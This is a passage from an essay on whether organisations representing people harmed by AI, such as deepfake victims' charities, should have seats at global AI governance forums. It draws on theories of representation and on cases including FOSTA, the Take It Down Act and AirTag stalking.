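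Sexual deepfakes show why this is a serious challenge. If women had voted on whether men may circulate fake sexual images of them, and had lost, the images would be no less wrong, so the wrong done to victims is not a failure to consult them. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related complaint that arguments from the principle do not specify clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. A victim may need an enforceable right more than a say. Refuge's 2023 requests for action by ministers, police and companies fit that view better than they fit the all-affected principle.

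Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, defend giving affected people a say on other grounds. They argue that listening to people is part of treating them as equals, and that it matters even when it does not improve the outcome. Part of their evidence is a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not find the division fairer when the algorithm was explained to them, but they did when the group could discuss and change the result, although 80 per cent of groups changed nothing. They may have valued the chance to speak, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they may have realised that the division was already as good as they could get. The participants also took part themselves, whereas a woman who has never heard of the UN Dialogue may feel no more respected because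 a charity spoke there on her behalf.

Equal relations is one of the grounds that Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen reject, so the philosophical dispute is still open. The first premise is easier to defend in a weaker form. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. If a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The investigation might lead to a seat for their organisation, or it might equally show that they need a better law.

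### Do the forums decide anything?

The second premise looks weak at first, because most of these texts are voluntary and may not affect anyone. Many decisions that do change people's lives happen elsewhere. *The Right to AI* (2025), which argues that citizens must be able to deliberate on how AI systems use data and what goals they pursue, gives loans, university admissions and the recommendation of political content as examples. Banks, universities and online platforms make those decisions and don't need a summit's approval to do so.

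The usual reply is that voluntary texts have indirect effects. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda, notes that statements of AI principles may be meant to have effects similar to enforceable regulation. They could have such effects by steering research money towards the dangers they name, influencing what safety institutes test for, or supplying wording that legislators later copy.

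The evidence for these effects is uneven. The agreement in Seoul to link safety institutes tied that summit directly to testing. It is harder to show that a declaration moved research money. Britain and the United States may have used the Bletchley summit to announce institutes they would have created anyway.

A forum can also matter by deciding what others will discuss. Several philosophers in Fung and Gray's book would apply the all-affected principle to the power to set agendas as well as to explicit decisions. Goodin's version covers even a "proposal for proposals", which describes most of what AI summits produce.

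The second premise is therefore true of the bodies that drafted the AI Act's code of practice and the Council of Europe's convention, and plausible for a summit that gives safety institutes work to do. It is doubtful for a declaration that nobody follows up. That is a weak argument against seats, though, because letting a charity comment on a declaration with no effects is unlikely to do much harm.

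### Do governments already represent everyone?

Even if affected people should have a say and the forums matter, citizens may already have their say through their governments. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* allows for this, since it says the affected public can have a say directly, through open consultation, or indirectly, through representation. Women, for example, have the same votes as men in a democracy and make up about half the electorate. Ministers answer to a parliament and to voters, who can remove them, whereas a charity answers to its trustees and funders. Ministers also have to weigh the harm from deepfakes against fraud, unemployment and pandemics, while a charity can properly press for one cause.

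Equality is another reason to leave representation to governments. If a British charity had a seat alongside the British government, the women it serves would have two representatives, while people with an equally serious problem but no organisation would have one. A charity that dislikes its government's position can campaign at home, where it has access to ministers, newspapers and courts. Ordinary politics can also produce results, as when Britain made sharing altered intimate images an offence in 2023.

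Supporters of seats have four replies, and some are better than others.

Elections are poor at registering the interests of small groups. Women targeted with sexual deepfakes are a minority of voters, even though women as a whole are not, and their problem decides few elections. A voter has to choose a party for its whole programme, so she cannot support its tax policy and separately tell it what to do about image generators. Warren argues that people have several sets of interests, each shared with different people, and that constituencies based on where they live capture only some of them. Lagerspetz, though generally critical of the all-affected principle, gives an example that supports this point. If a thousand people have a serious stake in a decision and a million others with no stake can vote on it, the million can outvote the thousand. Goodin had argued that the votes of people with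 no stake would be random and cancel out, but Lagerspetz answers that people often vote from prejudice or mistaken ideas of their own interests.

The second reply is that harm crosses borders. A woman in Kenya may be harmed by a tool that a Californian company makes under American law, and she has no vote in the United States. Her own government may have little influence in the forum, or may not be there. Nalwoga's *India AI Impact Summit* reports that only two African heads of state came to New Delhi, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from four other African countries, and that only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration. But this is mainly an argument for including more governments and paying their delegates' fares. It supports a seat for a Kenyan women's organisation only if the Kenyan government is absent or unwilling to raise the subject.

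States can also cause the harm themselves. Governments commonly run or commission the biometric surveillance and predictive policing criticised in the open letter before Bletchley. When the police use an algorithm that underestimates the danger a woman is in, as reportedly happened in Spain, the interior ministry is a poor choice to represent her. Many of the governments that took part in the UN Dialogue do not hold free elections, so they cannot cite their voters' consent to justify keeping out an organisation of their critics. This is the strongest of the four replies because it removes the assumption behind the objection.

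The last reply is that nobody elected the companies either, yet they held most of the speaking slots in Dublin and signed the White House accord. In *Put Women at the Center of Global AI Governance*, Athreya (2026) complains that US officials held a technology meeting before the December 2026 G20 summit and pressed other governments there to defer to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other chief executives. Athreya describes the resulting principles as entirely voluntary and says they don't mention harms. Governments can defend the companies' presence by saying that companies know their own systems and have to carry out whatever they promise. That is a reason to hear them, and a charity that knows how abusers use those systems can offer a similar one. But a forum could also treat the two equally by excluding the companies, so the comparison alone doesn't justify giving a charity a seat.

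Together, the replies show that representation by governments has gaps, which are worst for small groups and for people whose own state harms or ignores them. An elected government may still have the right to speak for women. The objection remains strong, especially against giving outside groups a vote, when democracies meet about a problem that each can handle at home.

### Undressing tools and an engineered pandemic

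Some image tools can turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a realistic nude. The people affected are fairly easy to identify. They include those whose photographs someone has already altered, most of them women and girls, and a much larger number who are at risk because their pictures are online. They have far more at stake in a rule against such tools than the users who would lose a feature. Any version of the all-affected principle that counts important interests or weighs stakes gives them a strong claim to a say in that rule.

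Organisations of targeted women have the strongest claim to a say in a body that writes duties for the makers of image tools, where they should at least see and comment on the drafts, and in a safety institute that is deciding whether to test for this kind of misuse. Their claim is weaker at a summit that might give the subject one sentence, and they have no special claim in a session on preventing model theft.

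National politics can also deal with these tools, up to a point. Minnesota passed a law against AI tools that produce fake nude images. Athreya says it would have been the first of its kind, but xAI, whose Grok system was at the centre of a scandal over such images in 2026, persuaded a federal court to block it. The state's elected representatives had acted without help from a global forum, and a seat at a summit would not have changed the ruling. But the case weakens the suggestion that victims can simply rely on legislators at home.

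Now suppose the danger is a pandemic that someone engineers with the help of AI. Everyone is at risk. Some people would probably suffer more than others, such as people with weak immune systems or in countries with few hospitals, but much would depend on the pathogen, which nobody can know in advance. The principle therefore doesn't single out any group whose organisation should have a seat, and Refuge has no better claim than the chess federation. Specialists in infectious disease should take part because of their knowledge, not because they are also at risk.

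The case for an equal say is strongest when everyone's stake is roughly equal, even in the view of Angell and Huseby, who favour weighted votes. Elected governments are then the natural representatives, if they are present. A meeting on pandemics therefore has more reason to bring in the missing African governments than to add charities. Randomly chosen members of the public could also contribute. Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes that global AI bodies create "docking points", where leaders would consider evidence from public deliberations around the world.

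Precautions against a risk that everyone shares may burden some people more than others. If governments restrict what AI models will say about viruses, biologists could lose a research tool, and a laboratory in a poor country might find it harder to obtain an exemption than one in a rich country. Patients waiting for a treatment might have to wait longer. These groups would be affected even though they are no more exposed to a pandemic than anyone else, so the people who meet to draft the restrictions should hear from them.

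A summit that covers both image tools and pandemics needs more than one guest list. Survivors' organisations could help with the wording on image tools, but they would have no more standing than anyone else on pandemics. They and everyone at risk from a pandemic would still have an interest in how the organisers divide the time between the two subjects.

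## Who may speak for the people affected

A woman targeted with sexual deepfakes may never have contacted Refuge, and she did not choose it to speak for her at a summit. The fairness argument for seats assumes that she gains a say when an organisation like Refuge takes part, but that depends on how the organisation is connected to her.

### Chosen, answerable or alike

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several things people mean when they call someone a representative. They may mean that the people she represents authorised her to act for them, as voters do at an election. They may mean that she is accountable to those people, who can make her answer for what she did and can usually replace her. Or they may mean that she resembles those people in some way that matters, which political scientists call descriptive representation. Pitkin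 thought none of these was enough, because they leave open what a representative should do once she has the job. In Pitkin's account, a representative must act in people's interests and respond to their wishes, and if she goes against those wishes she owes them a good explanation.

A victim authorises a lawyer by hiring her and can hold her accountable by dismissing her, even if the lawyer does not resemble the victim. A woman who tells a summit about the deepfakes a former partner made of her resembles other victims, but they did not send her and cannot recall her.

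Jane Mansbridge asked when resemblance is worth having in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). It has costs. It can encourage the belief that all women share some essential quality, and people may watch a representative less closely because she is like them. Mansbridge thought the benefits could outweigh these costs in four circumstances:

- Past mistreatment has left a group distrustful, so that its members speak more freely to one of their own.
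- The group's interests on a subject are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet worked them into definite positions.
- Other people have long doubted that members of the group are fit to govern.
- Past discrimination has made an institution look illegitimate to the group.

The first two can improve a forum's decisions, while the others concern the standing of the group and the institution. Mansbridge illustrates uncrystallised interests with Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993, who persuaded the Senate not to renew a patent on an emblem containing the Confederate flag. No candidate had campaigned on the subject, so voters could not have told anyone how to vote on it.

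When sexual deepfake tools first spread, organisations had not yet settled their views on matters such as removal deadlines. A woman who had lived through the abuse could respond immediately to an unfamiliar clause in a draft, whereas a spokesperson would have had to consult survivors first. That advantage shrinks as organisations settle their views, because a lawyer can then present them as well as a survivor can. Distrust is a longer-lasting reason for survivors to speak for themselves, particularly among women whom the police have failed.

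The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò gives a reason for caution in his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). Members of a disadvantaged group who reach influential forums have usually been selected by schooling, language, employer and passport, and are seldom typical of the rest of the group. If other participants defer to them as the voice of the group, those participants may attend to the concerns of its best-placed members. Táíwò doesn't oppose including them, but he would judge such efforts by what they change for people who never get in.

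His warning applies to AI forums such as the UN Dialogue, where accreditation rules and visa problems kept some people away. A survivor whose former partner is still looking for her may be unable to appear on a published programme, so the women in greatest danger are among the least likely to speak.

### Representatives who appoint themselves

Michael Saward, another political theorist, proposed treating representation as a claim people make. In *The Representative Claim* (2006) and later work, he describes how someone portrays a group and presents themselves as its spokesperson, and an audience accepts or rejects that portrayal. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said he represented many people in Africa and admitted that they had not asked him to. Saward does not dismiss such claims merely because nobody voted, but asks whether the people described could learn of the claim and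 object to it.

The audience for a claim to represent people may judge it differently from the people themselves. For example, ministers may accept that a charity speaks for abused women while many of those women disagree with it or have never heard of it.

Laura Montanaro's *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) sets a more demanding test. A self-appointed organisation can be legitimate if it gives the people affected by a decision a political presence, and if those people have some way to authorise it and hold it to account. They might join it, leave it, criticise it in public or start a rival. Montanaro worries that the people with real power over an organisation, such as its donors, may not be the people it claims to represent.

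Refuge has strong contact with the women affected but weak authorisation to speak for them. Its trustees and managers decide its position on AI. A woman rings its helpline because she is in danger, so her call is no evidence of her views on regulating image generators, and if she dislikes the charity's policy she can hardly be expected to seek emergency help elsewhere. Trustees can dismiss the chief executive, but the women who use the service don't elect the trustees. Public bodies pay for many of its services, and donors fund much of the rest. But its staff hear from women who would never join a campaign, so their picture of the abuse is broader than any single survivor's.

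A survivor-led group may have the opposite strengths. Omny Miranda Martone, chief executive of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association in the United States, is a survivor of deepfake pornography, according to *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”* (Williams, 2025). Martone therefore has the resemblance to other survivors that Mansbridge values. But a group can be survivor-led even if other survivors didn't choose its leader and can't remove them. A group whose members elect its committee would have a much better claim to speak for them than one whose founder appoints the board, though it could still speak only for its members. Small groups also tend to depend on a few grants, so losing one funder may threaten them more than losing the confidence of many survivors.

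The Association for Progressive Communications, the network that had a keynote at the UN Dialogue, is more clearly accountable than the other two, because its members choose its board and can leave. But the members it answers to are digital-rights groups, and a woman harmed by AI is at least one step further removed. Much of its money comes from governments and foundations, including Sweden's aid agency.

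Refuge could honestly report what women tell its staff, Martone could describe what happened to her and to others she knows, and the network could state what its members agreed. None of the three could truthfully say what all women targeted with deepfakes want. The objection that nobody elected these groups is strongest when they, or the organisers who invite them, make that broader claim.

### FOSTA: two groups with a claim to speak

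The difficulty is greatest when organisations representing the same people want opposite things. In 2018 the US Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA. Section 3 made it a federal crime to run an online platform intending to promote or facilitate prostitution. The penalties are higher if the case involves the prostitution of five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards sex trafficking, meaning commercial sex that involves force, fraud, coercion or a child. FOSTA also narrowed Section 230, the law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

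Many anti-trafficking organisations campaigned for the bill. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) recounts that supporters said it would give the police a way to pursue the websites where traffickers advertised. Sex workers' organisations opposed it, arguing that the same websites let people screen clients, agree terms in advance and stay off the street. Freedom Network USA, a coalition of groups that help trafficked people, also had doubts, so opinion did not divide neatly between advocates for trafficked people and advocates for sex workers. One person may also belong to both groups, at different times or at once. The Senate passed the bill by 97 votes to 2.

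The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case under Section 3, in June 2020. Nobody had sought restitution for victims under the section. One person had sued for damages, partly under Section 3, and a court dismissed the claim. Justice Department officials explained that the law was new and that older laws worked. From 2014 to 2020, the department had brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms, mostly for racketeering and money laundering.

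These figures are five years old and cover only the new offence and its remedies, not the lawsuits that became possible because FOSTA narrowed Section 230. But they do show that prosecutors had little immediate need for the power that supporters had called essential.

It is harder to say whether the law made anyone less safe. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for advertising commercial sex, within five days of FOSTA's enactment. Afterwards many platforms moved abroad and the trade spread across smaller sites and social media, which made it harder for investigators to collect tips and evidence. GAO concluded that nobody could determine whether the law or the seizure had caused these changes. Much of the business had similarly moved to Backpage after Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010.

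Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed sex workers for *Erased* (2020). Nearly three quarters of about 100 online respondents reported greater economic instability after the two events, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The survey had no random sample or comparison group, and Blunt and Wolf worked with a collective that opposed the law. Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp compared American cities as Craigslist introduced its erotic-services section, and estimated that murders of women fell. That fits what sex workers said about screening clients, though it concerns another website in an earlier decade. In January 2021, advocacy groups told President Joe Biden that FOSTA had also made trafficked people harder to find and help, according to the Daily Dot. The groups were campaigners, but what investigators told the GAO about evidence gives their claim some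 support.

If Congress had been an AI summit with one seat for "people harmed by the online sex trade", an anti-trafficking organisation would probably have filled it, and the organisers could have sincerely said that they had heard from those affected. In Saward's terms, the audience accepted the claim to speak for these people, while many of them loudly rejected it. Montanaro's test is also difficult to apply here, because a woman under a trafficker's control cannot join an organisation, leave it or contradict it. Somebody else has to speak for her, and the people with most at stake cannot correct a mistake.

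### The Take It Down Act: agreement on the harm, not on the remedy

The dispute over sexual images is narrower, because the organisations agree about who the victims are. The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including sexual deepfakes. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms must also remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them.

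Senator Ted Cruz, one of the two lead sponsors of the Take It Down Act, credited Elliston Berry and her mother with influencing the law, the Associated Press reported. They had visited his office after Snapchat failed for nearly a year to remove a deepfake of Berry made when she was 14. They had no seat on any committee and represented only themselves.

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), founded by a victim of image-based abuse, had campaigned for a federal offence since 2013. Its president, the law professor Mary Anne Franks, drafted a model law that year, and much of her language is in the Act. She welcomed the new crime but had one serious reservation, which was that the Act exempts a person who appears in the image. In the podcast discussion *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), she said she thought Congress meant to protect people who share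 pictures of themselves, but the wording might also protect a man who publishes a video of himself with a former partner.

CCRI objected mainly to the 48-hour rule. Franks called it a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped them. She argued that anyone could misuse such a broad rule to remove lawful pictures, and that the government could enforce it selectively. She also argued that its wording covered images that were not intimate abuse and, apparently by accident, left out deepfakes. Representative Frank Pallone proposed an amendment to deter false reports, but the House rejected it.

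Other victims' organisations put much less weight on these dangers. In *Take It Down Act Signed Into Law*, RAINN, a large American organisation against sexual violence, called the Act a major milestone for survivors. Williams reports that Martone was "elated". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which had also campaigned for FOSTA, called it a victory for survivors. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who had discovered deepfakes of herself, told Williams that she had weighed the criticism and decided that young women could not wait. So survivors and organisations that survivors founded were on both sides. Shared experience had made them all take the harm seriously, but they couldn't know from it whether a particular removal rule would work.

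The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) took a position in between. Its paper *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* strongly supports the Act's aim and says that CCRI, too, had long wanted fast and reliable removal. But it warns that platforms in a hurry might delete whatever anyone reported. The Act does not require people to supply a link to the image, and it sets no penalty for malicious reports. Platforms might also start scanning private messages. The duty covers sites that host what users post, so sites that select their own material, as many "revenge porn" sites do, could escape it altogether. Someone who heard only from NCOSE would have missed these concerns. Hearing only from CCRI might have led them to underestimate how many victims wanted the rule anyway.

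The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large platforms beforehand, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" (undressing) tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removal. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. The agency also opened a website for complaints and was still encouraging people to use it in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). These notices do not report any fines being imposed.

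Criminal enforcement has gone further. In April 2026 James Strahler, who had used AI tools to make sexual images of women and harassed his victims, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. According to NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, authorities have also seized two websites that distributed sexual deepfakes. CCRI had supported making such publication a crime, so these results do not settle its disagreement with the others.

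There is also little evidence about the removal rule. Franks told Feiner (2026), in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, that the law might be a "paper tiger" against the worst companies and a weapon against unpopular ones. The letters to nudify companies are slight evidence against the first fear, and whether any of those companies pays a penalty will be stronger evidence. Testing the second fear would require knowing how many removal requests platforms receive, how many are false and what the platforms delete. The Act does not require platforms to publish this information, as Techdirt (2026) points out, although some may add it to their existing transparency reports.

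### Who pays

Disagreement of this kind is honest as long as the organisations are free to say what they think, and money may restrict that freedom. The best-known evidence on advocacy groups and corporate funding comes from medicine. In a 2017 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Matthew McCoy and colleagues studied 104 of the largest patient-advocacy organisations in the United States. At least 83 per cent received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and nearly 40 per cent had a current or former industry executive on their governing board.

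The study counted money and board members but did not test whether either had changed what an organisation said. A company may simply fund groups that already agree with it. Still, a regulator that hears from a patients' group about a drug's price would want to know whether the manufacturer pays some of the group's staff.

Nobody appears to have made an equivalent count for technology companies and abuse charities, but individual links are easy to find. Meta supported the creation of StopNCII.org, a service run by a British charity that helps platforms block intimate images without victims having to upload them. Meta also provided initial funding for a similar American service for children. Its head of women's safety, Cindy Southworth, previously worked at NNEDV, where she founded the technology project. There are good reasons for such links, since a tool for blocking images across platforms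 is useless unless the platforms adopt it, but the links also give a charity something to lose if it criticises the company.

The Take It Down Act is a weak test of whether companies have captured the charities that agree with them. Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok and Snap all supported it, as did most victims' groups. Franks was suspicious of the companies' enthusiasm and feared that they expected no enforcement. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, suggested in the same podcast that the removal rule was cheaper for them than other proposals before Congress. Either way, the companies had their own reasons to support the Act, so a charity's agreement with them is no sign of capture. NNEDV also raised many objections to a rule that Meta favoured, which counts against any simple account of its former employee's influence.

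A better test would compare the positions of charities with and without funding from technology companies on a proposal that companies oppose and that would clearly benefit victims, such as requiring the developer of an image tool to compensate them. Government funding deserves the same scrutiny, because a charity that runs refuges under public contracts may hesitate to tell a forum that the police are using a bad algorithm.

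### When service providers stand in for families

Even a fully independent charity can be a poor substitute for the people it serves. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using an algorithm to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined the county's documents in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, a study of AI in three American public services. The county described community engagement as a priority and cited six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". An evaluation listed these stakeholders as child-welfare staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family-court judge.

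None of the 22 documents in the study, which cover all three services, shows families whom the algorithm scored taking part. In separate research by Brown and colleagues in 2019, affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child, a more basic challenge than most of the professionals' questions. Pandey and Saxena found no official document recording that the county had considered, or even rejected, this objection. The documents do record a question about whether the tool would collect new data.

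The finding is based on documents, and a parent may have spoken at a meeting without anyone writing it down. The two researchers who did the coding also had to judge what was missing, which is hard to do consistently. The families' objection could also have reached the designers through Rhema Vaithianathan, who was lead author of the county's report on how it developed the tool and a co-author of the 2019 research. But the county had already been using the tool for three years when that research appeared.

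The case shows how a proxy can fail without bad faith. A family-support agency may depend on the county for referrals and contracts. Its staff may also accept that somebody has to assess families, and so discuss how to do it well, while a parent asks whether a computer should be doing it at all. Similarly, in a discussion of police risk scores, an abuse charity might ask for a more accurate algorithm when many of the women it helps would prefer an officer who listened.

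Technology companies are sometimes tempted to speak for affected people, arguing that they already consult their users. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems, interviewed ten of them, and found that companies involve outsiders mainly to please customers and comply with rules. Most of the sample came from an online research panel, so it may not reflect the largest AI developers. The finding is still plausible, because a woman shown in a deepfake is usually not a customer of the company whose tool produced it.

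### Choosing better delegates

Forums could let each constituency choose its own delegate, as the Global Fund does. This works best where members are easy to identify, as in trade unions, which have membership lists and can hold a ballot. Women targeted with deepfakes have no such list, many do not know that the images exist, and compiling a list would be dangerous. In practice, organisations that work with victims would vote, and survivors would still depend on those organisations to consult them. A small survivors' group would also need protection against being outvoted by large charities.

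Passing a seat to a different organisation or region every two years would partly answer Táíwò, because no single spokesperson would become the permanent voice of millions of women. But each new delegate would have to learn the procedure, while companies and foreign ministries kept their experienced negotiators. Overlapping terms, with one delegate staying while another arrives, would reduce the loss of experience.

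An organisation could easily disclose its large donors, public contracts and any board members from the industry before it takes its seat. Others could then judge its position knowing about these ties, although disclosure wouldn't prevent capture. The same rule should apply to think tanks and academics, who may also take money from technology companies. A forum should keep the names of individual donors private where publishing them could put those donors in danger.

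FOSTA and the Take It Down Act are both reasons to give a community more than one seat. A drafting group on image abuse could hear from both CCRI and RAINN, and one on the sex trade could hear from both sex workers and anti-trafficking groups. The risk is that officials use disagreement as an excuse to ignore everyone, or side with whichever group already agrees with them. Congress heard the warnings about both laws and still passed them by huge majorities, so adding a second voice doesn't guarantee that officials will heed it. But it does make it harder for a forum to claim the support of "survivors" when survivors disagree.

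None of these measures helps much if the forum can choose what to do with the answer. Oakland, California, the partial exception in Pandey and Saxena's study, requires its city council to consider a privacy commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology. The researchers attribute the commission's influence to four conditions: the power to refuse was already in the law, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and it had to report every year. Even so, the commission's nine volunteers, who had no full-time staff, struggled to get documents from the police, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding them. A delegate elected by every survivor in Oakland would have had the same trouble getting documents.

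## What these groups know that officials and engineers may not

Someone who doubts that affected people have a right to a seat might still want Refuge to have one because of what its staff know. This argument depends on affected-group organisations having evidence that would improve a forum's decisions, and on a seat being the best way to get that evidence to the forum. The first claim can be true without the second, since a charity that could put everything useful it knows into a ten-page letter would not need a seat to share it.

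### Experience as expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that the people contributing to technical decisions should include "experience-based experts", who have no relevant qualification but have learned a subject by working at it or living with it. One example comes from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly in pens and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead but later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

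Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do or add to a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work properly with specialists. The farmers had contributory expertise, but neither side had the interactional expertise to talk usefully to the other. At least one side has to learn enough about the other's field, so either a charity's staff learn how AI models work or the engineers learn about domestic abuse. Collins and Evans also argue that experience gives special authority only within its own area, so a farmer who is an expert on hill sheep has none on reactor design.

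Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Alison Wylie defends a modest version in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003). She argues that people with little power sometimes have evidence that others lack, because they have to study the people who control their lives. She rejects the ideas that all members of a group see things alike and that oppressed people automatically know better. Whether such evidence helps with a particular question has to be checked each time.

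A woman whose partner monitors her may know exactly what he has found out but be wrong about how. Many people believe that static on a call is a sign of spyware. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* that static has not been a reliable sign in their experience of helping survivors at technology clinics. She might spend a week looking for a hidden app while he reads her messages through a shared account. A caseworker who has seen hundreds of such cases knows less about this man but more about what such men usually do, and would probably check the account first.

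### How AIDS activists changed clinical trials

The best-known example of patients improving research is American AIDS activism, which the sociologist Steven Epstein described in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) and his book *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s, trials of AIDS drugs often gave some participants a placebo and barred them from taking other medicines. Many participants were dying and had joined to get the drug. Some had their pills analysed to learn what they were taking, some pooled their pills with other participants so that everyone got some of the drug, and some secretly took forbidden medicines. This made the results less reliable than they appeared.

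Activists knew about this because they or their friends were in the trials. They argued that trials with fewer bans on other medicines and broader entry rules would produce better data, because participants would be willing to follow the rules. Some statisticians were allies because they already wanted trials to resemble ordinary medical practice more closely.

The activists had to learn a great deal before any of this worked. Mark Harrington of the New York group ACT UP had no scientific training, and began by listing the words he needed to understand. His list grew into a glossary for other members. Activists read trial protocols, went to conferences and found scientists who would teach them. By the early 1990s they were voting members of committees in the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government-funded network that ran many of the studies. This was years before HIV bodies such as the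 Global Fund gave communities board seats.

As some activists learned enough to talk to virologists, they grew apart from those who couldn't. Knowing how patients behave in a trial also didn't settle how much evidence a drug needs before approval. Activists had pressed for faster approval, but in 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, infuriated other activists by asking regulators to require a larger trial of the drug saquinavir before approving it.

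Epstein's account is good evidence that affected people can know something important about a technical question, but weaker evidence that people at an AI forum will listen to them. AIDS researchers needed patients for their trials, and ACT UP could fill the grounds of a government institute with protesters. An AI company doesn't need the cooperation of abused women to train or sell a model.

### The abuser who knows the password

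Security engineers begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and what the attacker can do. They usually assume the attacker is a distant stranger who has to break in. Diana Freed and colleagues showed that this assumption fits domestic abuse badly in *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (2018), a study of 89 survivors and professionals who worked with survivors. Most of the attacks they heard about needed little technical skill. The abuser often used the ordinary screens and menus of a phone or account, as an authorised user would. He might have bought the phone, set up the account or forced his partner to tell him the password. He could also answer her security questions, because he knew her mother's maiden name and her first school.

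Ordinary protections can fail against such a man, or even help him. A login code doesn't stop him if it goes to a phone he is holding, and a warning about a suspicious login may arrive in an inbox he reads. Advice to cut off contact can also be dangerous, because changing a phone number or deleting an account can alert the abuser and raise the risk. Kiera Brodie, who trains other organisations for Refuge, makes this point in *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, an interview for WAVE, a European network of women's organisations.

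Refuge describes a survivor it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser got into the cloud accounts linked to it and found her emergency accommodation. The police later recovered the watch and returned it to her. When a private investigator traced her to her next refuge, she reported it, and the police told her that no crime had occurred because she had not been harmed. The police missed the danger, and an engineer who asked only whether a stranger could break the watch's encryption would have missed it too.

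Caseworkers also notice devices that few people think of as surveillance equipment. In Warren-Lister's *Key Learnings from Refuge's Tech Summit*, a Refuge specialist warns that abusers can interfere with personal alarms, glucose monitors and online medical appointments. Knowledge of a community also matters when defining image abuse. Brodie points out that a photograph of a woman without her headscarf may be a serious violation for her, though a British official might not think of it as intimate. If a forum limited image abuse to images of nudity or sexual activity, it would leave that woman out, perhaps without knowing it.

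### AirTag: a stranger's tracker in a husband's hands

Apple began selling the AirTag, a tracker about the size of a large coin for things like keys and luggage, in April 2021. Nearby Apple devices pick up its Bluetooth signal and pass on its location to the owner. Apple expected that people might use it for stalking and built in two protections. An iPhone would warn its user if someone else's AirTag was travelling with them, and the tag would make a sound after three days away from its owner.

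Both protections had gaps that mattered most to women being tracked by someone close to them. Android phones gave no warning. If a woman lived with the man tracking her, the three-day count restarted each time the tag came near his iPhone, so the tag might never make a sound. Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* demonstrated these problems in May 2021 by letting a colleague track him. In June, Apple cut the delay to a random time between eight and 24 hours. In December, Apple released an Android app, but people had to install it and run a scan themselves, which they would do only if they were already suspicious.

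Reports of stalking followed. In 2022 the news site Motherboard obtained eight months of records from eight American police departments and found 150 reports that mentioned AirTags. In 50 of these, a woman had called because she received alerts or otherwise believed someone was tracking her, and about half of those women suspected a particular man, often a former partner. These figures are an undercount, since a woman who received no alert had little reason to call the police.

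Apple said in February 2022 that it had been working with safety groups and the police. It announced alerts that would come sooner and a message during setup saying that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places. NNEDV, the American domestic-violence network, wanted common rules for all makers of trackers. In May 2023, Apple and Google published a draft standard for detecting unwanted trackers, which they said drew on advice from safety and advocacy groups. NNEDV endorsed it. A year later, both companies released alerts that work on both iPhones and Android phones, for AirTags and other makers' compatible trackers.

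It is impossible to say how much of this the advocates caused, because journalists, the police and people suing Apple were pressing for changes at the same time. But people who work with survivors could have pointed out the main error before the launch, when the study by Freed and colleagues was already three years old. Alerts did not reach both kinds of phone until three years after the launch.

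AirTag also complicates the argument for seats, because advocates informed Apple through direct contact and public criticism, without a place at any summit. The companies then took their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body whose discussions anyone can join. An abuse charity may take part, but it needs someone with the time and vocabulary to follow a technical mailing list.

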